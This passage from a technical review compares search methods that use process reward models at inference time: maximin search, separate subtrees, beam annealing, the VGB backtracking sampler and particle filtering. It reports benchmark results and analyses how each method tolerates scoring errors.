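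The guarantee also requires a valid $B$. In principle, a developer can estimate it from prefixes whose true values are known. Without such data, Joo and Klabjan set $B$ from how much the PRM's own scores vary within a solution, which need not be related to the PRM's error. On 100 MATH-500 problems, this rule gave 79% accuracy, while fixed values of $B$ gave between 71% and 78%. With the rule, the developer doesn't have to search for a good constant, but the best fixed value solved just one fewer problem.

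The main experiments used Skywork-o1-PRM-1.5B to guide two small models, with budgets of 16 and 64 parallel solutions. Both kinds of PRM beam search kept a quarter of the candidates in each round. These are the results on MATH-500:

| Guided model | Budget | Best-of-N | PRM beam search | Maximin search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 64 | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
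| Phi-3.5-mini | 16 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64 | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Maximin search beat PRM beam search by 0.6 to 4.4 points and best-of-N by 0.4 to 4.4 points. The extra selection work added only about 0.3% to the running time, so even a small gain is worthwhile.

The paper's headline average improvement of 17% to 35% over PRM beam search sounds much larger than the absolute gain because it is relative and gives very low AIME scores the same weight as the others. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and a budget of 16, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 8.9% to 16.7%, which is a relative gain of 88% but only about two more problems out of 30. The averages in the paper's results table are also smaller than those in its text, ranging from about 3% to 28% depending on the model and budget.

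Another test added independent random noise to the PRM's scores on the 100-problem subset. With noise of standard deviation 1, PRM beam search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%. With standard deviation 3, the losses were 16.9% and 5.4%. Variety in the beam therefore protects against independent noise as well as the shared errors that motivated the method. The small losses under heavy noise suggest that much of the accuracy in this test did not depend on choosing the right prefixes.

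### Separate subtrees

A simpler way to keep the beam varied is to split it into independent parts. *Diverse verifier tree search* starts several subtrees from the problem statement and keeps the highest-scoring step within each one. An overrated group of prefixes can then displace others only within its own subtree. *ETS* (2025) describes this method as more accurate than ordinary beam search when the beam is wide, but possibly less able to share stored computation between prefixes.

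*Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) compared separate subtrees with a single tree on AIME 2024. The separate subtrees were never worse, and they helped more as the budget grew. Earlier work had found them worse at small budgets. The paper suggests that its score-weighted vote for choosing the answer may explain the difference.

*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) adds a check for redundant steps within each subtree. If the candidate next steps have nearly the same meaning, the method keeps only the few highest-scoring steps eligible. If their meanings differ, it keeps them all eligible. The method therefore prunes strictly where a mistake does the least harm, because a discarded step has a close substitute among the remaining steps.

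### Starting wide and narrowing later

A search can also vary its caution over time. Hu and colleagues start with a wide beam and shrink it as the solution develops, a method they call beam annealing. At step $t$ the beam width is

$$b_t=\max(b_0-kt,\;b_{\min}).$$

By default, the beam width starts at 12 and falls by one with each 30-token step, reaching its minimum of two after about 300 tokens.

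The search starts wide because PRMs seem least reliable at early steps. Hu and colleagues found that their PRM's training loss was highest there, and *ReARTeR* (2025) also reports less accurate early scores. Neither observation proves that the PRM makes larger errors at early steps. As with the weak early correlations discussed before, even perfect scores could produce this high loss, because the lowest possible cross-entropy is 0.69 at $q=0.5$ but 0.20 at $q=0.95$. Starting wide is still sensible because early prefixes contain little evidence about how the solution will end.

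*ReARTeR* instead corrects early scores by looking ahead. It moves a step's score part of the way towards the next step's score and stops looking further once the scores settle. Looking ahead requires extra generation, a drawback shared by the lookahead search that Snell and colleagues tested.

Beam annealing prunes gradually. With one continuation per prefix, which Hu and colleagues describe as the usual setting, the search starts 12 solutions and drops the lowest-scoring one at each step until two remain. The first cut removes a good prefix only if it scores lowest of the 12. The search never creates new branches, so it works like best-of-12 with low-scoring attempts stopped early.

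The next table compares this method with best-of-8 and with a greedy search that samples eight next steps and keeps one. The guided model is Qwen2-VL-7B, which reads images and text. The figures are average accuracies on four benchmarks.

| Labels used to train the scorer | Best-of-8 | Greedy search | Narrowing beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 59.8% | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Hard step labels | 60.3% | 60.3% | 60.9% |
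| Soft step labels | 61.5% | 61.2% | 62.4% |

The scorer trained only on final answers is unreliable on partial solutions. With this scorer, greedy search was 4.7 points worse than best-of-8, while the narrowing beam was only 1.7 points worse. With soft step labels, the narrowing beam was 0.9 points better than best-of-8 and used a similar number of tokens. Hu and colleagues did not compare the narrowing beam with a beam of constant width, so its advantage may come from starting more solutions rather than from the narrowing schedule.

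Soft labels beat hard ones by 1.5 points in the narrowing beam, which is consistent with the argument that search needs success probabilities. The source of the labels mattered about as much. The narrowing beam reached 62.3% when the PRM was trained on Qwen2-VL-7B's own rollouts and 61.1% when it was trained on Qwen2.5-VL-7B's.

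## Backtracking and sampling with an imperfect scorer

The searches described so far look for the highest scores. Another approach is to sample from the policy's own distribution, restricted to solutions that reach the right answer. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the policy writes solution $y$, the target is

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi(y)\times\mathbf{1}[\,y\text{ is correct}\,].$$

The sampler should then return one correct solution twice as often as another if the policy writes it twice as often. Sampling this way is meant to reduce dependence on the very highest scores, where the winner's curse does the most harm.

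With exact success probabilities, a sampler can reach this target one step at a time. From prefix $x$, it writes step $s$ with probability

$$\pi^*(s\mid x)=\pi(s\mid x)\,\frac{q(x,s)}{q(x)}.$$

When we multiply these probabilities along a solution, every intermediate $q$ cancels. The product is the policy's probability of the solution divided by the overall success rate if the solution is correct, and 0 if it is wrong.

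An invented two-step tree shows this. The policy starts by applying a formula 80% of the time and by splitting the problem into cases 20% of the time.

| First step | Second step | Policy probability | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula (0.8) | F1 (0.25) | 0.20 | Yes |
| Formula (0.8) | F2 (0.75) | 0.60 | No |
| Cases (0.2) | C1 (0.50) | 0.10 | Yes |
| Cases (0.2) | C2 (0.25) | 0.05 | Yes |
| Cases (0.2) | C3 (0.25) | 0.05 | No |

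The correct solutions have a total probability of 0.35, so the target probabilities are 57% for F1, 29% for C1 and 14% for C2. Since $q$ is 0.25 for the formula and 0.75 for the cases, the sampler weights these first steps $0.8\times0.25=0.20$ and $0.2\times0.75=0.15$, and picks the formula 57% of the time. After the cases, it picks C1 two times in three, so the overall probabilities are 29% for C1 and 14% for C2.

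Greedy search would always choose the cases. It would also always succeed, because the best next step never has a lower $q$ than the current prefix. For right-or-wrong answers and exact scores, sampling therefore adds only variety. With graded rewards, sampling can also raise the average reward. In the example from *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* where beam search fails despite exact values, one branch always gives a tiny reward, and the other gives 1 but only if a long run of later choices is right. With 20 binary choices, greedy search takes the first branch and gets 0.002. The sampler takes the second branch a third of the time and then makes the right choices, so it gets about 0.33 on average.

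### How small errors build up

Suppose that at each of 100 steps the policy writes a tidy step, a terse step or a fatal mistake, each with probability 1/3. A solution is correct if it contains no fatal mistake, so tidy and terse steps should be equally common in the output. The PRM is exact except that it scores a prefix 10% too high whenever the last step is tidy. (This is an example from *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* in different words.)

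The sampler now writes a tidy step with probability $1.1/2.1$, or 52.4%. A solution of 100 tidy steps comes up $(1.1/1.05)^{100}\approx105$ times as often as it should, although no score is off by more than 10%. To match the target distribution, we would have to replace about 19% of the sampler's solutions at 100 steps, 55% at 1,000 and 98% at 10,000. Such lengths are realistic when each step is a single token.

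All of these solutions are still correct because the PRM scores every fatal mistake at exactly zero. If it instead gave a fatal mistake 5% of a terse step's score, the sampler would have a 2.3% chance of making one at each step, and about 90% of 100-step solutions would contain at least one.

Errors build up because estimated scores don't cancel as the true ones do. The true $q$ of a prefix is the average of $q$ over its possible next steps, but a trained PRM's scores need not be consistent in this way. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure the inconsistency as a relative error $\varepsilon$ per step. They prove that the sampler's distribution after $t$ steps differs from the one its scores define by at most $2t\varepsilon$, measured the same way as the percentages above. For 100 steps, this bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$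 is below half a percent.

A scorer can also lag one step behind. In a second example from *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, each step is 0 or 1, and a correct sampler would write 1 about 73% of the time. If the scorer returns the value of the previous prefix, both options get the same score, so the sampler writes 1 only half the time. Every score is within a factor of two of the true value, but the scores don't help the sampler choose the next step. They do show whether the previous step was good, which would help a sampler that could backtrack.

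### A random walk that can go back

VGB, the algorithm in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, moves around the tree of prefixes at random, starting from the bare problem. It repeats these operations, where $\hat q$ is the PRM's estimate:

1. With probability 1/2, stay at the current prefix $x$. (The proof needs these pauses.)
2. Otherwise, give each possible next step $s$ the weight $\pi(s\mid x)\,\hat q(x,s)$.
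3. Give the option of deleting the last step the weight $\hat q(x)$.
4. Choose among these moves in proportion to their weights.

Without the third operation, this is the forward-only sampler. With exact scores, the forward weights add up to $q(x)$, so half of all moves go back, except at the start and at finished solutions. If the PRM overrates the formula at 0.75, the walk goes back with probability $0.75/(0.75+0.25)=75\%$, because the only correct continuation has weight 0.25. With a score of 0.10, the walk would go back only 29% of the time. It therefore tends to go back from overrated prefixes and continue from underrated ones.

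The wrong score also has no effect on the final proportions. Each link in the tree has a single weight, the policy's probability of the longer prefix multiplied by that prefix's score, and the walk uses that weight in both directions. In the long run, the walk spends time at each finished solution in proportion to the weight of the link leading to it. For F1, C1 and C2, those weights are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05, whatever score the PRM gives the formula. The forward-only sampler with the same error would produce F1 80% of the time instead of 57%.

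The method generalises one that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. They wanted to draw a random solution to a constraint problem, such as a true/false assignment that satisfies a logical formula, given only rough estimates of how many solutions each partial assignment has. Those counts correspond to $q$ when the policy chooses uniformly at random. A sampler that only moves forward accumulates the errors in the estimates, but a walk that can undo its choices can be as accurate as desired.

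*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) shows that VGB is a special case of a broader family of random processes that can rewind. *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model* (2026) extends VGB to language models that fill in tokens in any order.

### What the guarantee requires

The main theorem assumes that every score for an unfinished solution is within a factor $1+\varepsilon_V$ of the true value, and that the scores of finished solutions are exact. The walk then comes as close as desired to the target distribution after a number of moves that grows as

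$$H^2(1+\varepsilon_V)^4,$$

where $H$ is the number of steps in a solution and the formula leaves out logarithms. The walk may stop at an unfinished solution, so the algorithm may have to run about $H$ times, which brings the total to $H^3$. Making the walk stay longer at finished solutions reduces this to $H^2$. Scoring errors affect the running time but not the final proportions.

This seems to conflict with another result by Zhu and Lu, who prove that any method limited to sampling next steps and looking up scores can take time exponential in the number of steps $T$, roughly $(1+\varepsilon)^{2T/3}$. The two results assume different limits on error. Zhu and Lu limit the inconsistency between one step and the next, which allows the total error at an early prefix to grow to $(1+\varepsilon)^T$, while the VGB theorem limits the total error at every prefix.

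Exact final scores are available for a program with a complete test suite or a proof in a formal language, but not for a new mathematics problem, which has no answer key. If the PRM also scores the finished solutions, the walk samples them in proportion to those scores. Suppose the policy is right 5% of the time and the PRM gives correct solutions 0.9 and wrong ones 0.1. The output would be correct only 32% of the time, however long the walk runs. Best-of-64 with the same PRM would be correct 96% of the time, because the PRM ranks every correct solution above every wrong one. Sampling protects against rare, badly overrated solutions, but it gives up much of the benefit of a reliable ranking.

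A second theorem does not assume exact final scores and bounds the relative error only on average over the prefixes of correct solutions. Its guarantee is much weaker. With ten steps, scores typically within a factor of two and a 10% allowance for exceptions, VGB might produce a typical correct solution 19,200 times less often than the target does. The bound on running time also worsens, growing with the fifth power of $H$.

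*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* also proves that a limit on the PRM's absolute errors would not be enough for any efficient method. Suppose the policy writes one step, with $q=0.0001$, 99% of the time and another, with $q=0.5$, 1% of the time. A correct sampler chooses the common step 2% of the time. If the PRM scores that step 0.01 too high, the forward-only sampler chooses it 67% of the time.

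Ordinary training does little to prevent such errors. If the true value is 0.001 and the PRM outputs 0.01, the average cross-entropy loss rises by only 0.007. The paper leaves open when standard training methods meet its assumptions and whether other methods would suit guided generation better.

### Experiments with backtracking

The experiments cover five small tasks, none of which involves solving math problems. In most of them, the scorer is a small network trained on rollouts for that task.

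VGB stayed closer to the target than the forward-only sampler on a version of the tidy-and-terse example with a trained scorer, and its advantage grew with length. VGB also found correct outputs in less time on a task where some positions are much harder to score than others.

The other three tasks used language models. For balanced brackets, the researchers trained a small model on sequences in which 80% of brackets were square, and then gave it an opening that contained only round ones. They compared VGB with two baselines that generate a block of text at a time, with block lengths of 1 to 16 tokens and 2 to 32 candidates. No baseline setting beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

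To generate Python test cases, the researchers used Qwen2.5-0.5B. They collected 1,000 valid test cases from each method in each of 20 runs and compared their lengths with the target distribution. The average error was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for the forward-only sampler, a difference of about two standard errors. The share of distinct test cases was almost the same, at 37.4% and 37.0%.

In the last task, the same model had to write a sentence without the letter "e", with a simple formula as the scorer. GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those of the standard method, which checks the constraint at every token but never backtracks.

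These results show that backtracking can correct a learned scorer's errors, though it usually takes extra computation. They are a less direct test of the theorem, because the implementation stops as soon as it reaches a finished output, which saves time but can bias the results towards outputs that the walk reaches quickly.

### Particle methods

A particle method (also called particle filtering or sequential Monte Carlo) keeps a population of prefixes, called particles. In each round, the policy extends every prefix by one step, and the PRM assigns a weight to each extended prefix. The method then samples a new population of the same size, with replacement, in proportion to the weights. High-scoring prefixes tend to get several copies, while low-scoring ones tend to disappear but can survive.

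Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) applied this to mathematics in *Rollout Roulette*, using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 with a budget of 64 solutions. The tree search in the table is diverse verifier tree search, which keeps separate subtrees.

| Guided model | One solution | Best-of-N | Tree search | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8% | 46.6% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
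| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 58.6% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0% | 82.6% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6% | 83.0% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

Particle filtering did best with every model, though its lead was much smaller with the mathematics models. On AIME 2024, it beat tree search by one or two problems out of 30. The paper reports that particle filtering needs 4 to 16 times less computation than tree search to reach the same accuracy.

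A later comparison with the same PRM, in *Beyond the Frontier* (Tran, Le and colleagues, 2026), found no such advantage. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 32 candidates, particle filtering averaged 51.9% across four mathematics benchmarks, beam search 52.1% and best-of-N 52.6%. Best-of-N also used the fewest tokens. With Phi-4-mini, particle filtering scored 0.9 points higher than best-of-N and 0.7 points lower than beam search.

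The correct weights depend on what the scores estimate. Puri and colleagues treat each step's score as the probability that the step is acceptable, and look for solutions in which every step is accepted. That suits a PRM trained to judge steps. If the scores are success probabilities, the correct weight is instead the ratio $\hat q(\text{new prefix})/\hat q(\text{old prefix})$, and the intermediate estimates cancel when these ratios are multiplied along the solution.

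Their resampling rule also differs from both of these, because it copies a prefix with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the prefix's score. With scores between 0 and 1, a prefix scored 0.9 would be only 2.2 times as likely to be copied as one scored 0.1.

Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, found that the population often collapses onto a few prefixes because PRMs give overconfident scores at early steps. One round of resampling can't cause this collapse if the weights are $e^r$ and $r$ stays between 0 and 1, so their implementation probably uses a wider scale, such as log-odds. Their remedy makes resampling more random when a few prefixes hold most of the weight, but only in the first half of the solution. On 128 MATH500 problems, it raised accuracy from 60.2% to 66.4% with Qwen2.5-1.5B,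 but solved only one more problem with Qwen2.5-7B.

Ordinary particle methods can't recover a prefix they have dropped. Tran and colleagues therefore keep earlier prefixes available for resampling. In their cleanest comparison, where both methods used about 17,300 tokens per problem, this raised average accuracy from 51.1% to 53.8%.

Another variant kept every earlier prefix and always extended the highest-scoring ones. It never returned to older prefixes, because the ones it had just extended stayed in the pool and still outscored them. Choosing the best prefixes from a random subset of the pool fixed this. Average accuracy rose from 51.6% to 54.7%, which beat best-of-32 by two points with about a third fewer tokens.

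### How many particles are enough

Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, prove that particle filtering with the ratio weights gets close to the target if two conditions hold. No single step may raise the success probability by more than a factor $C$, and the distribution that the scores define at each length must be close to the true one. The distance from the target is then at most

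$$\sqrt{\frac{H^2\,C\,(D+1)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of particles and $D$ measures the mismatch between the two distributions. Unlike the main VGB theorem, this allows large errors on rare prefixes. Particles can also run in parallel, so the waiting time grows with $H$, whereas VGB's grows at least with $H^2$.

Even with perfect scores, particle filtering can need about $\sqrt H$ particles, because resampling is random. In a population of 64, a prefix with exactly average weight has a 37% chance of disappearing in each round. Golowich and colleagues avoid this by accepting or rejecting each new prefix separately, so one particle is enough when the scores are exact. But if the scores are off by a constant factor, every particle method that doesn't look ahead needs a population that grows with length, though possibly very slowly.

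### Which scoring errors each method tolerates

The next table assumes ratio weights for the particles.

| Error in the scores | Forward-only sampling | VGB | Particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unfinished prefixes too high by the same factor | No effect | Slower | Almost no effect |
| Score arrives one step late | No guidance | Goes back and corrects | Corrects in the next round |
| Limited relative errors that vary between prefixes | Build up with length | Slower | Needs more particles |
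| Good prefix scored near zero | Usually misses it | Very slow to reach it | Usually loses it |
| Wrong finished solution scored as correct | May return it | May return it | May return it |

All of these methods depend on the values of the scores as well as their ranking. Squaring every score preserves the ranking and so leaves a beam search unchanged, but in the two-step tree it lowers the forward-only sampler's chance of choosing the formula from 57% to 31%. Squaring also turns a $q$ of 0.01 into 0.0001, and this hundredfold error multiplies VGB's bound on the number of moves by 100 million.

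The scores must also reflect the guided policy's own chance of success. The product $\pi(s\mid x)\,q(x,s)$ is the probability that the policy writes a step and then goes on to succeed. If $q$ describes another model's chance of success, the product is no longer that probability, and the sampler targets the wrong distribution.

Errors from hard labels are easier to tolerate than errors from policy mismatch. A PRM that perfectly learned hard labels from eight rollouts would overrate a prefix by at most a factor of eight. VGB would still reach the target if finished solutions had exact scores, although its bound on the number of moves would be 4,096 times larger. The error from policy mismatch has no such limit. Llama-3.2-1B solves AIME problems in 0.4% of attempts, but the uncalibrated scores in Park and colleagues' tests were typically off by about 0.4, roughly a hundred times that success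 rate.

Experiments on mathematics suggest that matching the target distribution matters less than the theory implies. Golowich and colleagues ran particle filtering and best-of-32 a hundred times on each MATH500 problem, using a small Qwen2.5 model and the Qwen PRM. Particle filtering was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems. They also made the PRM's scores more or less extreme on ten of the problems. Scores that matched the target distribution less closely often gave higher accuracy, even when the method returned a random particle instead of the highest-scoring one. They suspect that extreme scores remove wrong prefixes more effectively but also lose some kinds of correct solution. This loss moves the output away from the target distribution but does no harm on a problem that needs only one right answer.
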